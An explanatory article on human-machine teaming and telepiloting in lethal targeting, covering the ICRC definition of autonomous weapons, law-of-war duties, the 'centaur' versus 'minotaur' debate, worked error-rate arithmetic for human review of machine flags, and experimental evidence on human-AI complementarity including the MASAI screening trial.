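# Human-machine teaming and telepiloting in lethal decisions

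## What are human-machine teaming and telepiloting?

In military use, human-machine teaming means that a person and a machine share the work of finding, identifying, choosing and striking a target. Telepiloting means steering a vehicle or weapon from a distance, over a radio, satellite or cable link, using what its sensors show. The two overlap. A soldier in a cellar who flies a small armed drone using its camera feed is telepiloting. If software on the drone also picks out vehicles, or keeps it on course during the final approach to the target, the soldier and the software are also a team.

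These practices have given rise to a broader claim that people and machines together make sounder decisions about lethal force than either would alone, and that remotely piloted weapons can provide this combination. If so, armed forces have less need of autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets after activation without further human intervention. Much of the argument depends on whether a weapon has "a human in the loop", a loose phrase that describes a pilot who watches a target for an hour but can be stretched to cover an officer who switches a weapon on and turns to other work.

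### One strike, four arrangements

American forces call the sequence of a strike "find-fix-finish". Robert Work, then the second-ranking official of the US Department of Defense, added assessing the result and passing it on in a 2016 speech in Brussels, *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*. He said that machines could help at every step. For comparing weapons, a slightly different division is useful: a person or machine has to find an object, identify it, decide whether to attack it, guide the weapon onto it, and assess what the strike did.

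Suppose that enemy soldiers have taken over a farm truck and use it to carry mortar shells to the front. The truck is now parked in a farmyard. Villagers drive trucks of the same make along the same road. The attacking army has small drones that explode on the target.

The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches the camera picture, spots the truck and sees men loading crates. The operator judges from the shape of the crates and the men's uniforms that the crates hold shells, checks the yard for anyone else, and steers the drone in. If a child comes out of the barn in the last seconds, the operator can turn the drone away, provided the link still works. The machine relays pictures and commands, and the operator makes all the judgements. How much of the flying the human does varies, even among remotely piloted drones. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Paul Scharre (2015) noted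 that pilots flew the American Predator and Reaper by stick and rudder, sometimes from the other side of the globe, while operators directed the largely automated Global Hawk with a keyboard and mouse.

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets or plans for a person to accept or reject. This moves the human decision to the middle of the sequence. The software searches pictures from several drones, and perhaps some intercepted radio traffic, and flags the truck as a probable ammunition carrier. If an officer approves the strike, a pilot flies it as before. The officer might study the video for ten minutes or might approve the truck as one line in a long list, and would count as "in the loop" either way.

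Terminal guidance, or last-mile autonomy, automates only the final approach of a strike. The operator finds a target such as a truck, identifies it, decides to strike it and marks it on the screen, and onboard software then steers the drone into it. The drone can hit the truck even if the link fails, but the operator then can't call off the strike if a child comes out of a nearby barn.

In the autonomous case, nobody on the attacking side needs to see the truck. A commander gives the drone a description of the kind of vehicle to hit, an area to search and a time limit, and activates it. The drone flies until its sensors detect a match, then strikes.

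| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Decision support with human approval | Terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator, by camera | Software | Operator, by camera | Weapon's sensors |
| Identify | Operator | Software proposes, officer checks | Operator | Match with a stored description |
| Decide | Operator, on this truck | Officer, on this truck | Operator, on this truck | Commander, on a kind of target, beforehand |
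| Guide | Operator | Operator | Operator, then software | Software |
| Assess | Operator | Officer, perhaps with software | Operator, usually through another drone | Whoever looks afterwards |
| Last chance to stop | Just before impact, if the link works | Just before impact, if the link works | When the software takes over, or later if the link works | Activation, unless someone supervises |

### What makes a weapon autonomous

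Distinguishing a drone with terminal guidance from an autonomous one requires a definition. The most widely used comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The weapon strikes when its sensors detect heat, shape, movement, weight or sound that fits a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the specific object the weapon will hit, and probably will not know which object it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

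Under the ICRC's definition, an autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and it also includes some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, and the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles. The definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, such as navigating or locking on to a target that a person has already picked. The ICRC treats decision-support systems as a separate subject.

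So the truck drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, but it could become one mid-flight. If the software loses the truck behind the barn and locks onto the next vehicle of the same shape, the machine has selected the target, regardless of which one the operator intended.

A weapon described as "autonomous" may still have a person watching it. According to the ICRC, forces today typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. A person may have more opportunity to stop a supervised gun on a ship than a terminally guided drone that has lost its link. Deveraux (2026) argues that the United States should revise its policy on these weapons to define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement,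 instead of focusing on what an operator can or cannot do after activation. The truck example supports that advice, since most of the differences among the four arrangements arise before the drone's final approach.

### What the law asks, and at which step

The law of war places three duties on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions requires constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify the target, limit incidental harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

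Distinction matters most when identifying the target. The farm truck is a hard case because it is a civilian object that has become a military one through its use. The ICRC discusses a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers, and concludes that it is a lawful target only while it is used that way. Somebody therefore has to know that the truck is carrying shells today. Proportionality applies at the decision, when a person must weigh the expected harm to the family in the farmhouse against the military value of destroying a load of mortar shells. Precautions apply from the first search for information to the final approach, because the duty to call off an attack continues while the attack is under way. Assessment also matters if another strike may follow, because a soldier whom the explosion has wounded and put out of the fight is no longer a lawful target.

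The drone pilot can meet these duties in order, with the truck in view. An officer approving a proposal can meet them only as far as the information on the screen allows, and an operator using terminal guidance may lose the ability to cancel the strike some seconds before impact. The user of an autonomous weapon has to meet them all at activation. The ICRC holds that the user must then judge every strike the weapon might carry out, whatever might trigger it, over the whole area and period of operation, and must allow for foreseeable changes during that time. It is difficult to see how anyone could do this when the target profile fits a common make of truck and villagers use the road. The ICRC classes almost the same case as high risk, where soldiers have repurposed trucks and fleeing civilians are travelling in similar ones. It considers a profile based on an enemy submarine's sonar signature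 much safer. It wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and to ban those that target people.

That is the reading of an organisation campaigning for new law, and not all states share it. They disagree even about whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation or only when the sensors pick out a particular object. The ICRC argues for activation, reasoning that the law requires human assessments and no human can make one later. Its reading of the rules on precautions also bears on telepiloting. Those rules may require an attacker to replace an autonomous weapon with one that lets a person intervene before the strike, if this is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians.

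### Where the idea came from

The vocabulary dates from 2015. Scharre, a former infantryman in the US Army's Ranger regiment, was then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In March of that year he wrote that machine intelligence is "brittle" because it can beat people at narrow tasks but fails, often badly, outside the conditions its programmers allowed for. He thought human intelligence adapts to change and copes with ambiguity, and that the best system would combine the two, as in "centaur" chess, where a player consults a program before moving. He expected the limits of machines to hold "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks. Those advances have since come, which is a good reason to test his argument again.

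In London that September, according to Defense News's *Human-Machine Collaboration Could Be Key to Offset Strategy* (2015), Work said that "human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming" would be the basis of the Pentagon's "third offset strategy". An offset strategy uses technology and new ways of organising forces to make up for an opponent's strengths without having to match them. Battlefield nuclear weapons had served that purpose in the 1950s and guided munitions from the 1970s, and artificial intelligence was to be next.

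In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, delivered at CNAS in December, Work (2015) distinguished human-machine collaboration from combat teaming, which people now tend to conflate. In collaboration, machines help people decide. His example was the F-35 pilot's helmet, which condenses data from all round the aircraft into one display. In combat teaming, people operate alongside unmanned systems, as the crew of an Apache helicopter does with the Gray Eagle drone. By these definitions, using a decision-support system is collaboration, and using a drone under a nearby crew's direction is combat teaming.

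Work said that "humans should be the only ones to decide" when to use lethal force, except in defence against attacks too fast for people to follow, such as salvos of missiles. Yet the last of the five building blocks he listed for the strategy was a class of weapons that he called "semi-autonomous" when he described it and "autonomous" when he summed up a few moments later. He also had a political reason for keeping people central. He hypothesised that authoritarian governments distrust their own soldiers and would drift towards full automation, so that America's people would be an advantage in the contest.

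Journalists and analysts supplied the centaur image. Freedberg (2015), in *Centaur Army*, covered a speech that Work gave in November and wrote that chess would appeal to officers uneasy about robots that decide to kill, because the software advises and the person makes the final decision. After the same speech, Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, equated Work's phrase with "centaur warfighting". He wrote that mixed teams were the best in chess and that "they will be the best in combat as well". In 2016 he brought the term into legal scholarship with "Centaur Warfighting: The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation", in the *Temple International & Comparative Law Journal*. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, dispute the image and expect artificial intelligence to direct teams of people instead.

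### Three claims to keep apart

The case for teaming and telepiloting contains three claims, and any one of them could be true while another was false.

One claim is that people and machines have different strengths. Whether this is true depends on the task and the time. Evidence for it from 2015 may no longer hold, because software has improved a great deal since then while people's abilities have not.

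Another claim is that combining the two makes decisions more robust, meaning that they stay accurate in conditions nobody planned for, including when an enemy is trying to deceive. A difference in strengths does not guarantee this. If the software mistakes a villager's truck for the ammunition carrier, and the officer has a few seconds to look and habitually agrees, the pair will be no more accurate than the software alone. The evidence that would vindicate the centaur is complementarity, in which the team outperforms the better of its two members working alone, not just the weaker one.

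The remaining claim is that remote piloting can deliver the combination. Scharre's 2015 posts do not claim this. He expected remote operations to have a role, but he also thought that people would have to be forward on the battlefield, particularly for command when long-range communications were poor. The truck example raises a further difficulty, because a drone under plain manual control lets the operator apply judgement at the farmyard but adds almost no machine judgement. The operator and drone become a team in the sense that matters here only when software helps to find and identify the truck or to hit it, and the operator can contribute after launch only while the link works.

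## Why might a team make better targeting decisions than a person or a machine alone?

A team might make better targeting decisions because people and machines make different mistakes, so each might catch some of the other's. Software can search the pictures from a dozen drones all night without slowing down, while people doing the same work get tired and start to see what they expect to see. But the software has learned what an ammunition truck looks like from examples, and it can fail on images unlike them, which is the brittleness that Scharre described. A group of MIT students altered a photograph of a tabby cat so slightly that any person would still see a cat, but a Google image classifier labeled it guacamole.

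Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, illustrated human flexibility with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer who in September 1983 distrusted a computer warning of incoming American missiles and reported a false alarm. Scharre wrote that an automatic system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". In briefing slides, Scharre (2018) added that one failure can repeat across many machines. A tired pilot might mistake a bus for a troop carrier once, but every weapon running the same software may repeat the mistake whenever a similar bus drives by.

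An experiment supports the general idea that people and machines make different errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort 1,200 photographs of everyday things (cars, bears, ovens) into 16 categories, with four levels of visual noise added. For some pictures, at least five of the six people who saw them were wrong, while at least four of the five programs were right. For others, all six people were right and confident, and at most one program was. The programs are old now and the pictures had nothing to do with war, so the study doesn't show how today's targeting software goes wrong.

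### Operator, moral agent, fail-safe

Scharre distinguished three jobs that a person does in a strike, and found all three in a single incident from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E jets targeted a mobile radar in Serbia with the AGM-130, which an officer in the aircraft flies by remote control using the infrared camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds from impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could identify as a radar.

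The officer was the "essential operator", since the weapon could not have hit anything accurately without him. He was also a "moral agent", who judged that the target was not worth the probable harm, and a "fail-safe", who could stop the attack when the facts differed from the plan. He was telepiloting the weapon, which worked because the picture and the commands got through until the last moment.

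Scharre proposes giving the operator's job to the machine, which will often do it better, and keeping people for the other two jobs. His model is C-RAM, an American gun system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. Radars find and track the incoming rounds, and software marks off the sky around friendly aircraft as a zone where the gun may not fire. A person then confirms that each target really is a rocket or shell, checks for friendly aircraft, and presses a button to authorise firing. Requiring a press each time also helps stop one error from being repeated, which Scharre compared to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange. This protection is partial. In 2003 human operators failed to stop American Patriot air-defence batteries from shooting down two friendly aircraft, though they could halt the system before it shot down more.

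The moral agent's job has little to do with accuracy. In a lecture at Stanford, Scharre recalled a little girl in Afghanistan who was scouting near his team on behalf of enemy fighters. He believes that a robot built to comply with the rules of war would have fired at her, according to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*. Lawyers could dispute his reading of the rules, but the example shows a kind of judgement that can't be measured by counting correct and incorrect identifications. The arithmetic below concerns the fail-safe role.

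### A worked example

Suppose a drone survey picks up 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic that most of the objects are not targets.

The machine flags 90% of the 20 targets and 5% of the 980 other objects, which gives 18 correct flags and 49 false alarms. Nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong, despite the 5% error rate, because non-targets far outnumber targets. A person judging all 1,000 objects alone accepts 90% of the targets and 10% of the rest, which gives 18 correct identifications and 98 false alarms.

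If the person reviews only the objects the machine has flagged, and judges them as accurately as before, they will accept about 16 of the 18 correct flags (90%) and about 5 of the 49 false alarms (10%). The number of wrongly accepted objects falls from 49 to about 5, even though neither the person nor the machine has become more accurate. At two minutes per object, checking the 67 flags takes a little over two hours. Checking all thousand objects would take 33 hours, and nobody could judge well for that long.

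The reason is that an object that isn't a target gets through only if the machine flags it and the person then accepts it. So the rates multiply:

*team's false-alarm rate = machine's false-alarm rate × chance that the person accepts a false alarm the machine has raised*

With an independent reviewer, this is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or about 5 objects out of 980. The second factor is the person's error rate on objects that have already fooled the machine, when the person knows the machine has flagged them. This can be much higher than the person's error rate on objects in general. If the reviewer tends to follow the machine and accepts 80% of its false alarms, the result becomes 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. Then 39 wrong objects get through, and the human in the loop has removed only 10 of the machine's 49 errors.

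Review also makes the team miss more real targets, because the same multiplication applies to them. The machine flags 90% of them and the person accepts 90% of those, so the team finds 81%. It misses about 4 targets where the machine alone would miss 2, and one of the extra misses might be a mortar crew that goes on firing. A reviewer who sees only the flags can remove objects from the list but not add any, so the team can't find more targets than the machine does.

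*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) finds the same trade-off in a model of computer security where analysts check automatic alerts. When the analysts can check every alert instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. Detection falls because the analysts recognise only 90% of real attacks, so they wrongly dismiss more of them when they check every alert.

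A commander who will accept a few more misses could instead drop the reviewer and make the machine stricter. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that without a limit on false alarms, a checker could catch every error by rejecting everything. A fair comparison between the team and the machine therefore has to hold one kind of error fixed. The textbook assumption is that the machine's scores for targets and for other objects form two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, raising the machine's threshold until it finds only 16 targets, as the team does, reduces its false alarms to about 20.

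The independent reviewer, with 5, does much better than a stricter setting with no reviewer, while the reviewer who follows the machine, with 39, does worse. On these numbers, a reviewer who accepts more than about 40% of the machine's false alarms makes the decisions worse than the stricter setting alone would.

The machine can also be set to flag more objects, which suits a reviewer who is good at rejecting false alarms. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on how people use such advice, reports that it can help to tune a system's error rates to the strengths and weaknesses of the person using it. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a machine set to flag 95% of targets would also flag 10% of other objects, and after independent review about 17 targets and 10 wrong objects would remain. The team recovers one target but makes five more errors and has a much longer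 list to check.

### What happens when the enemy deceives the machine

Now suppose the enemy puts out inflatable trucks, which fool the software but not a careful person. The machine's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 30%, so it raises 294 false alarms, of which about 29 remain after independent review.

| Arrangement | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms, ordinary conditions | False alarms, machine deceived |
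|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 18 | 2 | 49 | 294 |
| Person alone | 18 | 2 | 98 | 98 |
| Machine with independent reviewer | 16 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| Machine with reviewer who accepts 80% of its false alarms | 16 | 4 | 39 | 235 |

The team is not immune. Its false alarms go up sixfold, just as the machine's do, because the rates still multiply. Robustness here means that the damage stays tolerable: the team makes fewer false alarms when the enemy has deceived its software than the machine makes on an ordinary day. With a compliant reviewer that protection mostly disappears. (The last row assumes that this reviewer still accepts 90% of the correct flags. One who agrees with everything would find a target or two more.)

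The example favors the team by assuming that the decoys fool only the machine. If they are good enough that a person watching the same video accepts 60% of them, 176 get through, which is more than the person alone would have let through in ordinary conditions. The example also ignores how the decoys add to the reviewer's work, raising the number of flags to check from 67 to 312. If the same two hours or so are available, the time for each flag drops from two minutes to about 26 seconds.

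Having a person review the machine's flags guards against false detections, such as those caused by decoys, but does nothing about hidden targets that the machine misses. Suppose camouflage nets halve the machine's detection rate, so that it flags only 9 of the 20 targets. The reviewer approves about 8 of those and never sees the other 11. A person searching alone might have found 18.

Scharre acknowledged in 2016 that when a chess game allows only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, a human partner adds nothing to the computer and may introduce errors. He likened this to defence against salvos of missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that calls for Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, argues more generally that autonomy is most useful in the same conditions in which the software is most fragile and operators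 are most inclined to accept whatever it proposes. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* starts from a similar observation but argues against the usual demand for a human in the loop, on the grounds that oversight corrects fewer errors when decisions are fast and information is incomplete. Both papers could be right about the facts. A legal rule that a person must approve each strike would not ensure that the person had enough time to assess it.

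### How independent can a second judgement be?

A reviewer may accept a machine's false alarm out of deference to the flag, and later experiments on automation bias measure this deference. The reviewer may also look properly and make the same mistake, because whatever led the software to classify the object as a truck makes it look like a truck to people too. These shared mistakes occur even when the reviewer and the software each classify the object without access to the other's answer.

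Steyvers and colleagues estimated how large that overlap is. People judged the pictures without seeing the programs' answers, and a statistical model combined the two sets of judgements afterwards. After accounting for the right answer, the correlation between a person's judgements and a program's was about 0.4, where zero would mean no relation. It was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. Real pairs therefore only approach the ideal result that multiplication gives in the worked example. But a person might still be a better reviewer than a second program, because the second program is more likely to repeat the first one's errors.

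They also found that the gain has limits. They counted a mixed pair as complementary only if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs, whereas the usual test is whether it beats its better member alone. Mixed pairs passed only in a fairly narrow band where the person and the program were about equally accurate. Outside that band, the stronger judge did better with a partner of its own kind. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reached a similar result by simulating a procedure in which a person and a machine judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The procedure beat both the machine and a majority vote of people when the machine was slightly more accurate than a person and the two erred on different cases. As software improves, a given task may enter a band like this and later leave it.

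One way to keep a person's errors separate from a machine's is to give the person separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats the benefit of assistance as what the machine's advice adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using that advice badly. The paper concentrates on correlation neglect, the habit of treating the machine's opinion as new evidence although it draws on what the person has already seen. For example, an officer sees a blurred shape on drone video and thinks it may be an ammunition truck. Software working from the same video flags it as one. The officer counts the same evidence twice and now feels nearly sure.

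In the model, the best choice depends on how much of the machine's information duplicates the person's. With little duplication, the assisted person does better than either alone until the machine becomes very good, at which point the machine should decide by itself. With moderate duplication, a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, and assistance becomes worthwhile only once the machine has improved. With a great deal of duplication, assistance is never the best option, and the best choice switches from the person alone to the machine alone. In every case, the machine alone eventually becomes the best option if machines improve and people's use of them does not. These results are mathematical rather than measured, but they offer practical advice for the farmyard case. An officer who has a second camera angle, or a villager's phone call about what the truck is carrying, is a more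 useful reviewer than one who watches the software's own feed.

A good reviewer should still take the machine's flag into account. In the worked example, an object picked at random has a 2% chance of being a target, while a flagged object has a 27% chance. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) works out that an ideal reviewer would require less evidence to call an object a target if the machine had flagged it. This difference shrinks as the reviewer gets better at telling targets from other objects unaided. Some readiness to agree is therefore rational, so an observer who sees an officer approve most of the list can't tell from that alone whether the officer is thinking.

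An evaluation of the team needs to examine separately the cases where the machine was wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) divides disagreements into "opportunity", where the person would be right and the machine wrong, and "risk", the reverse. Among the 67 flags in the example, the opportunity is the 44 false alarms that an independent person would reject, and the risk is the 2 real targets that the same person would reject. Assistance can make people more accurate where the machine is right and less accurate where it is wrong, leaving their average score unchanged. A trial that reports only the average would then not show that people had become worse at catching the machine's errors, which is what they were there to do.

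There is a further difficulty that matters especially in war, where nobody knows how well the machine will work against a trick it hasn't met. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person can be certain of gaining from a machine of unknown quality. If the person's errors and the machine's tend to run in opposite directions, or are unrelated, a cautious use of the machine is sure to help, as long as its predictions have at least some minimum connection with the truth. If the errors run together, a guaranteed gain requires that

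*γ < δ × n*

where *γ* is the greatest plausible overlap between the errors, *δ* is the weakest plausible connection between the machine's predictions and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in the person's own judgements that is noise. The more their errors overlap, the better the machine has to be or the worse the person. At that point the reason to use the machine is mostly that the person is weak, which Byun and Wilder describe as a move towards automation. They compared people with large language models on forecasting and social-science questions and found that the errors did run together. Asking the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap without reliably removing it. Predicting events is a long way from recognising vehicles, and failing to guarantee a gain is different from ruling one out. Still, it is a poor result for anyone who assumes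 that human and machine errors are complementary by nature.

### Centaurs or minotaurs?

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many experiments, people did better with a machine's help than without it mainly because the machine was more accurate than they were. They could have improved as much by always following its advice. In that case, accuracy is not a reason to involve a person, though there may still be legal and ethical reasons.

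Sparrow and Henschke argue in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* that people will do the physical work in these teams while machines direct them. The title contrasts a centaur, which has a human head on an animal's body, with a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body. They argue that "AI heads are still better than robot bodies". Machines already plan, calculate and sort large amounts of data well, but they have trouble crossing mud or clearing a building. In an Amazon warehouse, software decides what to fetch and where to store it, and the workers who lift and pack could not find the goods without its directions. Long-haul truck drivers increasingly follow routes that an algorithm assigns. A gun crew could work this way too, with soldiers towing and loading the gun while software picks the targets.

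This can happen without anyone deciding to put the machine in command. If the software draws on more sensors than a soldier has, overruling it may endanger the soldier's comrades, so the soldier comes to treat its advice as an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM, Scharre's model centaur, is already a minotaur, because the operator is unlikely to overrule the machine. In the worked example, a minotaur is a team whose reviewer accepts nearly all the false alarms. Sparrow and Henschke concede that the label depends on where one draws the team's boundary, since an AI squad leader might still answer to a human officer.

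On the U.S. Army War College's podcast *AI* (2023), Scharre replied to Sparrow that the minotaur was a good concern to raise, and presumably not what anyone wants. But he said that armed forces choose how to use a technology, much as China and the United States have made different choices about facial recognition. He said some tasks may belong to people even if machines could do them better, and described decisions about the use of force as the essence of the military profession. Sparrow doubted that armed forces would be so free to choose. He said that if an enemy hands command to machines and it works, objections about dehumanisation will be hard to sustain.

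In the same conversation, Scharre gave up the chess analogy behind the term "centaur", because chess programs are now so good that a human partner "just gets in the way". This undercuts the expectation that a mixed team will stay ahead on familiar tasks. It matters less for robustness, because chess has fixed rules, a board that both players can see, and no decoys. Scharre has accordingly shifted from arguing about what people do better to arguing about what they ought to be responsible for. That argument holds however good the software becomes. But formal approval isn't enough to meet that responsibility, because a person who approves a strike without the time or information to judge it is acting as neither a moral agent nor a fail-safe.

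Even some supporters of the centaur treat the slide as a natural tendency. Barry and Wilcox, of the US Army War College, call it "minotaur drift" in an article for the Modern War Institute, and want commanders to allow it only as a deliberate choice. Part of the danger is that the drift reinforces itself. As Sparrow said on the podcast, people quickly lose skills that they hand to machines, so an army could not count on having capable human generals to fall back on. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models the same concern, treating the power to detect an error as the sum of baseline evidence, human skill and an automated checker. While the checker works, skilled people look like a cost to cut. If the checker is disrupted, detection depends on whatever skill the organisation has kept.

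## Do human-machine teams outperform either alone in experiments?

Across hundreds of experiments, teams of people and AI have on average done better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Few of these experiments concern weapons. Results also differ widely between tasks, and some of those differences matter for targeting.

The broadest test that covers older kinds of AI, including image classifiers that resemble target-recognition software, is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) screened 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept 74, which described 106 experiments. To qualify, a paper had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Participants included doctors, students and many crowdworkers,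 who do small online jobs for pay. Several experiments tried more than one arrangement, giving 370 comparisons in total.

The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, it is

*g = (team's average score − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores*

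Zero means no difference. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

On average, the teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better member working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This shows that AI helps people, but the average team did not achieve complementarity, which requires outperforming both members. An organisation that already had both the person and the software, and cared only about the measured score, would have done better to use the stronger one alone.

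This benchmark is slightly too strict, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be inflated by chance. It is still the right benchmark for testing the claim that a person makes a strike decision more accurate.

In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than their better member by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, they did better by 0.19. Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, too few to be sure of the gain, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something involves both inspiration and routine filling-in, so each partner can do the part that suits it. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers. An officer who looks at a flagged truck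 and approves or rejects it is in the same position.

The results also varied widely between experiments, and almost none of that variation was sampling noise. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how any particular system will perform.

### The stronger partner

The best predictor of a team's success was which partner performed better alone. Teams beat both partners by an average of 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people.

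In one set of experiments in the meta-analysis, human-machine teams outperformed both people and software alone on one task but not on another. The researchers used the same screen layout and pool of participants for both tasks, with software that was 73% accurate on each. When classifying bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, little better than chance, and the team scored 69%. People would have scored 73% on the reviews by copying the software every time.

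In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the software is wrong, and that people who are bad at it overrule the software at the wrong moments. The meta-analysis did not test this hypothesis, but the bird and hotel-review results are consistent with it.

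If the meta-analysis is correct, human reviewers will gradually go from improving accuracy on routine images to reducing it as target-recognition software gets better. But a reviewer who lowers the average score by a point or two could still notice that the "trucks" in an unusual image are inflatable when the software does not. The experiments mostly measured performance under conditions the researchers had set up, so the meta-analysis is stronger evidence about accuracy than about robustness.

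### What happened to centaur chess

Chess went from one of these situations to the other in about two decades. In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

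Human-computer chess teams, known as centaurs, became famous in 2005, when two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and programs. The field included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov attributed the win to how well the amateurs directed their programs and checked one against another. Programs at the time were strong at calculation but had weaknesses in long-range planning that a person could make up for.

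Programs no longer have those weaknesses, and the best now easily beat any human player. Scharre had dropped the chess analogy for this reason by 2023. Correspondence chess gives a rough idea of what the human partner still contributes. Its international federation lets players use programs, and they have days to think about each move. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A player may still choose which lines the program examines more deeply, but this rarely changes the result.

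The 2005 finding was correct at the time but no longer holds. An army that keeps a person in the decision because a human-machine team outperforms the current software would have to repeat the comparison each time the software changed.

### Newer studies, with newer AI

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly predate chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, and found a similar result in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, teams outperformed people alone by 0.53. They did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 after the researchers removed eight experiments with outlying results.

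The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because fewer than one in ten included a score for the AI working alone. Most researchers still don't collect that score, so they can't tell whether the person contributed anything.

The replication uses new studies, but the same three people carried it out with the same statistical model. They delegated most of the work to AI agents, which searched for papers, read them and extracted the figures. The three people checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers. It found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. Errors that both agents made could still have gone undetected.

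The most useful finding for weapons design is that teams did better, relative to both people alone and the better member alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 meta-analysis also suggested this, but only three of its experiments had assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer result as exploratory too. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

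### A designed division of work in breast screening

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested such a division of work in breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women randomly assigned to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, two read those with the highest score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

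Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method. The share of women called back for a false alarm was almost the same, at 1.5% with the software and 1.4% without it. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software. A higher detection rate could come from finding slow tumours that would never have caused harm, so the researchers also followed the women until the next screening. In that follow-up, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the group with the software.

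In MASAI, at least one radiologist looked at every image, and the software's score determined whether a second did too. A radiologist could therefore still find a cancer that the software scored as low risk, whereas the reviewer in the earlier worked example saw only what the machine flagged. Equivalent software for drone video would send doubtful scenes to two analysts and ordinary scenes to one. This would require far more analysts than a system that shows people only the scenes it flags.

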